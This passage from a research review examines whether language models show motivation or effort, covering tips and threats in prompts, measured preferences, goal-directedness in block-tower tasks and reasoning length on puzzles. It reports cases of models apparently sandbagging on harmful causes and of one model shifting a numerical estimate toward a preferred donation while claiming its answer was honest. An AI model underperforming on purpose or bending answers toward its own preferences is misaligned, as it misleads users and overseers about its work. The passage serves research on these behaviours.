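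In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) measured how readily six models manipulate others and found a similar difference between kinds of stake. In a bargaining game, two players divided 100 tokens according to how much each claimed to value them, and the rules subtracted a penalty for overstating. The size of the penalty affected lying more than anything else the researchers varied, including whether the instructions allowed manipulation. The exception was the Llama model, which barely responded to the penalty and was the only one of the six that doesn't reason before answering. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the incentive was only a verbal restatement and had about a third as much influence as the instructions.

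In the bargaining game, the penalty changes which move earns the most tokens, so a model can respond to it by playing the game well. Wang and Song's bonus likewise changes which label earns the most. A tip for correctly answering a science question doesn't change which answer is correct, so it could help only by getting the model to use more of its ability. It didn't measurably do so in the tests by Meincke and colleagues or by Belotti and colleagues.

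## Reported motivation and preferred rewards

Researchers who promise a model a tip are guessing that it might want money. Two studies from 2026 didn't rely on such guesses. In one, researchers asked models how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks and compared the ratings with the quality of the answers. They concluded that models behave as if they have motivation. In the other, researchers worked out which outcomes each model preferred, then promised those outcomes in return for good work. They concluded that the preferences they measured don't motivate the models.

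### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks included writing programs, writing stories and counting to a billion. Each model rated its motivation for a task from 1 to 100 and did the task in a separate session, so the rating couldn't directly affect the answer. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness and apparent effort. Performance was the average of the seven scores.

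The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 when models rated the same task twice. The kind of task, such as programming or creative writing, accounted for 68 percent of the variation. Higher motivation ratings correlated with higher ratings for interest, challenge and value, and less strongly with higher confidence and lower fear.

Consistent ratings reflect differences between the tasks, but they could come from what models have learned about people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the judgments about people and 0.39 with the judgments about AI systems. The two sets of judgments were unrelated to each other. For example, models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people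 but not of AI. Both the character explanation and the distributional explanation predict such humanlike ratings, because human writing contains many opinions about which activities are enjoyable.

The link to performance matters more because it connects the ratings to something other than more ratings. Reported motivation had a correlation of 0.33 with judged performance, so differences in the ratings account for about 11 percent of the variation in performance (0.33 squared is 0.11). Its correlation with answer length was only 0.18.

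But some features of a task could affect both the motivation rating and the performance. The collection included 169 physical tasks that a language model can't do, 70 tasks that it should refuse for ethical or legal reasons, and 83 repetitive or exhausting ones. Together these make up at most a quarter of the tasks. The researchers cut answers off at 1,000 tokens, so no model could have finished the task of counting to a billion. If models rate such tasks low and then get low marks for not completing them, motivation and performance will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

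An invented example shows how large this correlation could be. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are impossible or forbidden, and that on these the ratings are 30 points lower and the performance scores 1.5 points lower. Within each group, ratings and performance are unrelated, with standard deviations of 15 points and 1 point. Across all the tasks, the standard deviations are then 19.2 and 1.17, and the correlation is

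r = (0.2 × 0.8 × 30 × 1.5) / (19.2 × 1.17) ≈ 0.32

This is close to the correlation Nahum and colleagues found. The real groups may differ less. A correlation calculated only on tasks the models can and will do would be much better evidence.

The models' explanations also suggest that ability affected their ratings. The words most typical of very low motivation included "capable", "physical" and "illegal" as well as "tedious". In a reply to a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the second study, its author argues that a model's rating of a task may itself be a prediction of how well it will do. Such a prediction would be useful, but it wouldn't be a motive.

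Nahum and colleagues also gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one task from each pair and do it, but stopped them once they had chosen. The chosen task had a motivation rating about 12 points higher, on average, than the rejected one. The strength of this link varied a lot between models. The researchers estimated that a ten-point advantage in the ratings tripled the odds that GPT-4o would choose a task, but raised the odds for Llama by only about a fifth.

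So the ratings predict something about behaviour. A model that prefers feasible, harmless tasks in one session will probably prefer them in the next. Either a stable want or a stable judgment about which tasks suit an AI assistant would produce this consistency.

### Ten prefixes and their wording

The researchers then tried to change the models' motivation by placing a short text before each task. They intended eight of these prefixes to motivate the models, for example by promising $1,000 or appealing to guilt, and two to demotivate them. The table gives averages across the five models.

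| Prefix | Reported motivation before the task | Judged performance | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Money to gain | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Money to lose | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
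| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised reported motivation, but none raised average performance. The threat of punishment led to the second-highest reported motivation and the worst performance, worse even than a prefix that called the task meaningless. Across the 40 combinations of eight prefixes and five models, performance rose significantly in one and fell significantly in 28.

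Most models did better with a prefix that threatened a loss of money than with one that promised a gain. Nahum and colleagues liken this to loss aversion, the human tendency to care more about losing money than about gaining it. But every model performed worse on average with either prefix than with none, so the threatened loss may have been a less harmful distraction than the promised gain.

They also argue that the prefixes cause the changes in behaviour through "motivational framing alone", since the same prefix came before every task. This design rules out the possibility that the prefixed tasks were harder or duller, but it doesn't separate the motivational content of a prefix from the rest of its wording. According to the futility prefix, the task is probably too difficult, effort will make no real difference, and "there is no point in trying hard". The last part works as an instruction,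 so a model that follows instructions would do less after reading it, whether or not anything like its motivation had changed.

GPT-4o's results support this reading. With the futility prefix, its reported motivation rose from 81.6 to 85.8 while its performance fell from 5.77 to 5.52, so a drop in reported motivation can't explain the worse answers.

With the guilt prefix, Mistral's reported motivation rose from 81 to 90, while its performance barely changed, from 5.105 to 5.108. If the rating measured a state that determined how hard the model worked, a nine-point rise should have had some effect on performance. A simpler explanation is that the prefix changed the likely answer to "How motivated are you?" but not the likely answer to the task.

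Another weakness is that the baseline had no prefix. A neutral sentence of similar length could have shown how much of each change comes from adding any text. Earlier experiments with irrelevant remarks and stray punctuation found that this can matter. For GPT-4o Mini, the published ratings from before and after the task are identical to three decimal places for all ten prefixes, so the researchers probably copied one set by mistake. The Mistral figures don't have this problem.

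The prefixes had much larger effects on choices between tasks. On average, models chose a task with $1,000 attached 81 percent of the time and a task with the futility prefix 12.5 percent of the time. But a reward makes one option better, and choosing that option takes no extra effort. Mistral chose the paid task 95 percent of the time, yet when it had only one task to do, the same offer lowered its performance from 5.11 to 5.01.

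### How to find out what a model prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman kept the task constant and changed only what the model would achieve by doing it well. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences so that they could offer it something it preferred.

They did this by repeatedly asking each model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach. The outcomes fell into four groups of 136 to 168 each: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They collected about 9,100 choices for a typical model and group, and presented each pair in both orders because models can be biased towards whichever option comes first.

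They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average value μ, called its utility, and lets the value vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is again the share of a normal distribution below z. Fitting means searching for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose, for example, that two outcomes differ in utility by 2.18 and each varies with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives the better one a 94 percent chance, because 2.18 / √2 is about 1.54 and Φ(1.54) is about 0.94.

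To check the fit, the researchers set aside 5 percent of the pairs and predicted the choice in each. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and group. The models almost always gave a higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, species or nationality.

Most of the preferences were unsurprising, such as people over animals and elephants over cockroaches. Others were probably not what the developers intended. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. If such rankings worked as motives, they could lead a model to help some users less than others.

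A good fit means that one ranking can summarise a model's choices, but it doesn't show whether the model works harder for the options it ranks higher. A person can have firm and consistent opinions about which of two charities does more good without working harder for either.

### Preferred outcomes against effort instructions

The main experiment used four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on what caused a technical failure, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other.

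Three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, judged which text was better. They saw the task and the two texts but not the promised outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The majority decided the result. Zhou and Ackerman left ties out of the win rates.

They used the same method for three other contrasts to check that something could change the quality of the writing. In the table, a win rate of 50 percent means no difference.

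| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate of the first | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Effort instruction | No effort instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but effort instructions clearly improved it in 25 of them. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement.

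Counting the ties brings the result for preferred outcomes even closer to zero, because only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons (46 percent) had a winner. Even at the upper end of the interval, preferred outcomes would win 53.6 percent of these and lose 46.4 percent. Across all comparisons, that 7.2-point difference is a net advantage of about 3 in every 100.

The effort instruction in the essay task told the model to use the maximum care and effort available and not to produce a "merely adequate" essay. It also called the essay "extremely important", which is a vague claim about stakes. The request for effort is more likely to explain the improvement than the claim about stakes, since preferred outcomes had almost no effect and the sentence about the user's career did little in the Wharton tests. But the researchers didn't test the two parts separately, so the results can't prove this.

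The figure of 76.8 percent makes effort instructions look more generally effective than they are, because it comes from tasks chosen for responding to them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the researchers first tried a strongly worded prompt on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, saw no improvement, and then looked for tasks where such wording did help. Since a reward can't improve work that nothing else improves, this was a sensible way to choose tasks for testing rewards.

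With the effort instruction, essays were about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, but length doesn't fully explain the improvement. Even after the researchers adjusted for it, a separate model's ratings showed deeper arguments in the essays and more specific plans for action in the reports. None of the features the researchers tracked differed reliably between preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

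The result for the "world-class" role fits the character explanation well. The prompt added no reward or request for extra effort, but it described a better writer, and the model wrote somewhat more like one. A learned association between such praise and better writing would produce the same result, and neither explanation requires the model to want to win.

### Ceiling effects, weak stakes and reasoning

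Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models might already be doing their best for all the outcomes, since even saving a single life is worth some effort. Texts written for preferred outcomes beat the baseline texts from the effort experiment 48.6 percent of the time. Effort instructions had easily beaten the same baseline, so the models had room to improve.

That baseline had stakes too, because it included a promise to fund health care at a children's hospital. So the researchers also compared preferred outcomes with a competition prompt with no stated outcome. Higher utilities still didn't lead to more wins, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 people.

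Another possibility is that the preferred and dispreferred outcomes weren't different enough. If so, a larger gap in utility should bring more wins for the preferred side. The estimated odds of winning rose by only 3 percent for each unit of utility, with a 95 percent interval from a 7 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so the interval leaves room for a real effect. If the smallest gap gave a win rate of 50 percent, the largest could give

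1.14^3.92 ≈ 1.67, and 1.67 / (1 + 1.67) ≈ 63 percent

The data don't show such a trend, but they don't rule it out. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3 percent of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this increase came entirely from political policies, apparently because models did worse work for policies they disliked. Models wrote no better for policies they favoured than when the prompt named no outcome.

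The models in the main experiment also wrote without reasoning first, so they may not have considered what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman turned reasoning on for the essay task and still found no effect, but they didn't repeat this for the other three tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, models solved 57.7 percent of problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5 percent for dispreferred ones and 57.3 percent with no incentive.

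A reader of the post objected that models can probably tell the scenario is fake. The author replied that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion, which is reasonable evidence, although a model doesn't always write down what influences it. The author also replied that harmful causes affected the work within the same scenario. This is weaker evidence, because a model could react to the mention of a bioweapon without believing that its essay would pay for one.

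The prompts may also have weakened the incentives. After the promised outcome, they told the model to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the competition or the funding. The effort instruction came last. A model that follows instructions might reasonably set the outcome aside and then act on the request for effort. Moving the outcome to the end, with an equally long neutral sentence for comparison, would show whether its position matters.

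The null result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that outcomes a model ranks highly in paired choices also work as rewards for better writing. It doesn't show that models have no motives, because the researchers didn't test the strongest models of the time and the rankings may not include what a model would work for, if anything.

### Why the harmful causes are hard to interpret

The models wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons designed for specific ethnic groups. Texts for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of comparisons, and 29.9 percent for grant abstracts. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes the models as apparently sandbagging, which would mean that they deliberately held back because they didn't want the cause funded.

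Safety training may also explain why the models wrote less for the harmful cause. On average, that cause shortened essays by 15 words, grant abstracts by 20 and incident reports by 25. Developers train models to refuse requests that would help someone cause serious harm, and some models did refuse these tasks. The researchers removed the refusals they detected before comparing the texts, but some of the remaining texts may have been partial refusals, in which the model complied but wrote less. Alarming text could also have distracted the models, as an email about shutdown did in the Wharton study.

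The choice of comparison adds to the difficulty. The effort and role experiments promised the same good cause on both sides, but here the researchers compared a harmful cause with no cause, so the prompts also differed in whether they mentioned a sponsor. That difference probably wasn't the main reason for the drop, since naming a good cause didn't make the texts worse in the same way.

The effect could involve a motive even if it came from training, because any values a model has came from training. If training had given a model something that works like an aversion to bioweapons, we would expect the model to do worse work in this experiment.

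In the existing experiment, the sponsor will fund the bioweapon if the model's essay wins, so a worse essay could mean that the model is acting to prevent that outcome or only that it is reacting to the alarming words. Reversing the consequence could help distinguish these explanations. If the sponsor will fund the bioweapon only if the essay loses, a model that acts to prevent the outcome should write a better essay, while one that reacts to the words should still write a worse one.

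The harmful causes also differ in kind from the dispreferred outcomes in the main experiment. Saving one jellyfish, for example, ranks low but isn't harmful. Models have reason to withhold help from a terrible cause, and training rewards them for doing so, but it doesn't similarly reward them for writing a worse essay when the beneficiary is a jellyfish.

### Where preferences do affect behaviour

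In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had each of five models rank 72 possible donation recipients by comparing them in pairs. They then tested whether each model's ranking predicted its advice, refusals and accuracy in separate conversations.

When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the model's advice matched its earlier ranking almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But the two questions were very similar, because the researchers had measured preferences by asking which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world". Anyone who answers that will probably recommend the same recipient for a donation. The result shows that the models' judgments are stable, but it doesn't show that they act on a separate desire.

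Refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give donation advice when the pair included a recipient they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A model trained to avoid controversial subjects might also show this pattern, if controversial recipients tend to rank low.

To test accuracy, Slama and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no reliable relationship between preference and accuracy, and one tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy tended to rise with preference (a correlation of 0.64), but only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred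 recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

The researchers found no effect on harder tasks in which the models used software tools, though they had too little data to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on this kind of work. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that are strong enough to produce a ranking but too weak to affect performance. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

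Preferences, even carefully measured ones, may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can earn money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted from separate questions to predict how models would play the last round of several games. The predictions differed from behaviour most consistently for the model's own monetary payoff.

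Effects are stronger when a task allows more than one answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would trigger a donation to a bad one. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly saying that its answer was honest.

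This shows that a promised outcome, such as a donation, can influence a model's answer even when the user asks for accuracy. It isn't evidence of greater effort, because the donation depended on which number the model gave, not on how well it did the task. A model could also have taken the mention of a good cause as a hint about which answer the user wanted, although the influence persisted when the user asked for the most accurate estimate.

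In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort more directly by telling models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, then counting how many times each model tried before it stopped. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all tried more often for some recipients than for others. Each model's number of attempts correlated with how much it said it liked the idea of a donation to that recipient (0.62, 0.50 and 0.42, respectively).

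Repeated attempts measure effort better than essay length does, and the prompt contained no instruction to persist more with some recipients than with others. This makes the experiment some of the best evidence for a motivational explanation. But the researchers call it exploratory, and with around 15 recipients, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Only Claude's result is clearly above that. The models may also have given up sooner on recipients that seemed risky or controversial. The analysis left out outright refusals, such as GPT-5.5's refusal of all 50 requests to send money to the Democratic National Committee, but milder caution could still look like a lack of enthusiasm.

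## Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

Most tasks have nothing as easy to count as repeated attempts to send bitcoin, so researchers often measure effort by the number of tokens a model writes. But an answer can be long because of padding, or short because the task needs no more. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 looked for the largest number in lists of increasing length. Its reasoning soon stopped getting longer, but its accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so it would be odd to call this a lack of effort.

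Another way to measure effort is to compare a model's performance on a task with the performance it is capable of. Effort is then the share of its ability that the model uses, regardless of how many tokens it generates.

### Performance relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a formula. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

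GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the model's performance on the task, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R* is the performance the model would achieve if it fully used the abilities it has shown elsewhere. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it did as well as its measured abilities allow.

As an invented example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are random and lie between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest have an average of 17. The model can't see the heights and has to measure them with an unreliable tool. Judging by how accurately it measures single blocks, it should be able to build towers that average 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2:

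GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67

Another model measures less accurately, so its towers could average at most 16 centimetres. If they average 15.9, the model scores 0.9, even though its towers are shorter. The formula therefore separates using an ability from having it, which accuracy alone can't do.

The score is accurate only if the estimate of the model's abilities is accurate. If a model also fails to use its full abilities when researchers test them separately, those abilities will look weaker than they are and its goal-directedness will look higher. A score of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model used its full abilities.

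### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. They also ran separate tests of the abilities that each task requires.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
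| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite random disruptions | The same abilities, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them | All of these |

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging four measurements halves the standard deviation. The researchers told the models that measurements were unreliable and that they could take as many as they liked.

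To estimate what a model could achieve in the tower task, they first had it estimate the height of one block at a time and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added an error drawn at random from that record to each block's true height, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and noted the true height of the resulting tower. E[R*] is the average of these tower heights.

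Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be uncertain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

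The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or stop. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model, at least on tasks with blocks.

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change goal-directedness with prompts. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". On the Information Gathering task, the first prompt improved performance and the second made it worse, particularly with five blocks. They chart the effects without giving figures, but report that performance with the first prompt was still far below what the model's abilities allowed. They tried the prompts on only this model and task, and a model with a lower initial score might have improved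 more.

Both prompts also work as instructions, like the futility prefix in the study by Nahum and colleagues, so the model's responses don't show that it wanted a taller tower.

### Whether the models slacked off

Everitt and colleagues ask whether models "sometimes slack off" and suggest that some may become less impatient near the end of a task. The low scores have several other possible explanations.

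Taking fewer measurements can be efficient. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two tallest three more times and built the best possible tower. It averaged only 2.5 measurements per block, but measuring the short blocks again would have been pointless. The goal-directedness score avoids this problem because it uses the height of the tower, not the number of measurements. Most models did build worse towers than they could have.

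Long conversations can also make models perform worse. To test this explanation, the researchers asked the Gemini models for the height of each block, one step at a time, and then for the tower, all in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, even though the conversation was at least as long, but there were exceptions, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the long conversations. Length therefore isn't the full explanation for the Gemini models, and the researchers didn't run this check on the others. Length remains a plausible influence, since Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, warns that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer.

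Taking the models through the steps also changed the instructions. At each step, the model had to give the height of a particular block, whereas the undivided task was only to build a tower. A model may measure more carefully when explicitly told to measure, just as models write better essays when told to take care. Adding "estimate every height accurately before you build" to the undivided task would show how much of the gap this explains.

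The models might also have had trouble combining skills. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always understood they had to measure the blocks before arranging them. But in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model can know the right order of steps without knowing how precise each step has to be.

Repetition loops affect the estimate of ability. When their only task was to measure a block, models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, especially weaker ones. The extra measurements raise the average number of measurements in that test and can make the height estimates more accurate. In the invented example, if loops had raised the estimated ability from 16.4 to 16.8 centimetres, the model's true score would be 0.86 instead of 0.67. Everitt and colleagues used medians in one comparison to limit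 this problem, but averages to compare measuring alone with measuring as part of a larger task.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish tasks quickly. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in writing tasks. The models tested could produce long, detailed answers when the prompt asked for them, but by default they often left out parts of the request, perhaps because training had penalised long answers.

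So the models did use less of their measured ability in the larger tasks. Calling this "slacking off" implies that they did so because they didn't care enough about the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more measurements is the best evidence for that reading, because it rules out the possibility that the model didn't know it needed more. But a model with a learned tendency to finish quickly could write the same thing.

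### Reasoning that gets shorter on hard puzzles

A better-known claim about effort came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of puzzle, made gradually harder, to test models that reason before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

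The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until the difficulty neared the level at which their accuracy fell to zero. Their reasoning then became shorter, even though it was mostly well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues called this a decline in "reasoning effort", which makes it sound as if the models gave up.

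Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test was unfair. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who can be left with whom, and no solution exists for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

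The impossible puzzles were a clear mistake, but output limits explain less of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy mostly collapsed before nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models decided to stop early, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This explanation replaces one motive with another and doesn't fit the errors well. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that was only abbreviating a correct solution would leave moves out, not make a wrong one.

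The revised version also drops the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remains, and in River Crossing it mostly starts at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. So the models may have known the method, as Lawsen's programs suggest, but failed to carry it out reliably over many steps.

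None of this directly explains why the reasoning got shorter. Lawsen observed that on large puzzles, models often skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves. The models may have switched to this method, which happened to need fewer tokens.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model could solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. It also used the most tokens on those versions, so failure doesn't always go with shorter reasoning.

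In the Tower of Hanoi test, the model gave only a few moves per request, so long answers were no longer a problem. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Its total token use fell, partly because each run ended at the first mistake, so early mistakes made runs shorter. But tokens per request also fell on the hardest puzzles, so shorter runs aren't the whole explanation.

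Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that models spend more tokens on problems they believe they can solve. When the researchers had two copies of the model work on a puzzle together, the pair kept using many tokens while failing, often by moving disks back and forth. The researchers took this as a sign that the pair thought the puzzle was solvable. But the token count is their only evidence for the belief, which makes the explanation circular. They could test the explanation by asking the model beforehand how likely it was to succeed and checking whether its answer predicted its token use.

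Some newer models reason less on harder problems, but this varies by model and task. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted research-style problems into four levels of difficulty. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's average output fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. Over all attempts, Kimi K2.6's output rose slightly. In *OckBench* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and often used many on problems they almost never solved.

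### What determines the length of reasoning

Some of the variation in length comes from how developers calculate rewards during training, and this can make a model look more or less hard-working. GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, rewards or penalises whole answers and divides the amount by the answer's length. If a wrong answer is penalised one point, each token in a 100-token answer loses 0.01 points, but each token in a 1,000-token answer loses only 0.001. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this pushes models towards long wrong answers, and may partly explain why the reasoning of one DeepSeek model grew steadily during training. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), people often took such growth as a sign that a model was learning to reason. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor under GRPO but stronger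 under a related method, where it makes answers shorter.

The length of a model's output can also depend on how familiar the problem is. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search method. The length of its output roughly matched the number of steps the method needed on new mazes of the kind it had trained on, but the two were unrelated on some other kinds of maze. On mazes with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Extra effort is an implausible explanation for such long output on an empty grid. However, the model learned by copying worked solutions, so it may be a poor guide to large models that developers also train with rewards for correct answers.

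In those larger models, reasoning length follows difficulty to some extent. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared the reasoning length of two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the time people took on the same problems. The models used more tokens on tasks that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 across six tasks. Even within arithmetic, harder problems nearly always led to longer reasoning. The models' token use therefore depends on the problem, but this doesn't show that they find hard problems tiring or worth the trouble.

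Many current models also have an explicit effort setting. For the GPT-OSS models, this setting is a keyword in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the models to reason for longer or shorter on average depending on the keyword. This prompt effect has a known cause and doesn't require a reward or threat. Anthropic similarly describes its effort setting as controlling how many tokens Claude uses, trading thoroughness against token efficiency.

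How the setting works seems to depend on the model and the task. Hu and Wang found that it hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic, and concluded that it acts as an upper limit. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on harder problems, including programming tasks, and found that it acted more like a multiplier. Even on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

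A higher setting also changes what models do with the extra tokens. Sun and colleagues found that models checked their work more often, whether or not they succeeded. On one programming test, the correct fix was sometimes in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 16 percent of tasks at the low setting and 75 percent at the second-highest. Most people wouldn't count the extra activity of looking up the fix as trying harder to solve the problem.

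More reasoning often improves results, but not always.

| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Data analysis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Computer use | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | – | 3.0 | – |

The scores for data analysis come from *Argo-Bench* (2026) and those for computer use from *CLASHarness* (2026). In *CLASHarness*, higher effort helped five of ten models and harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash, which repeated its reasoning and ran out of steps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered most on questions a model could solve some of the time, and made little difference on those it nearly always or almost never solved.

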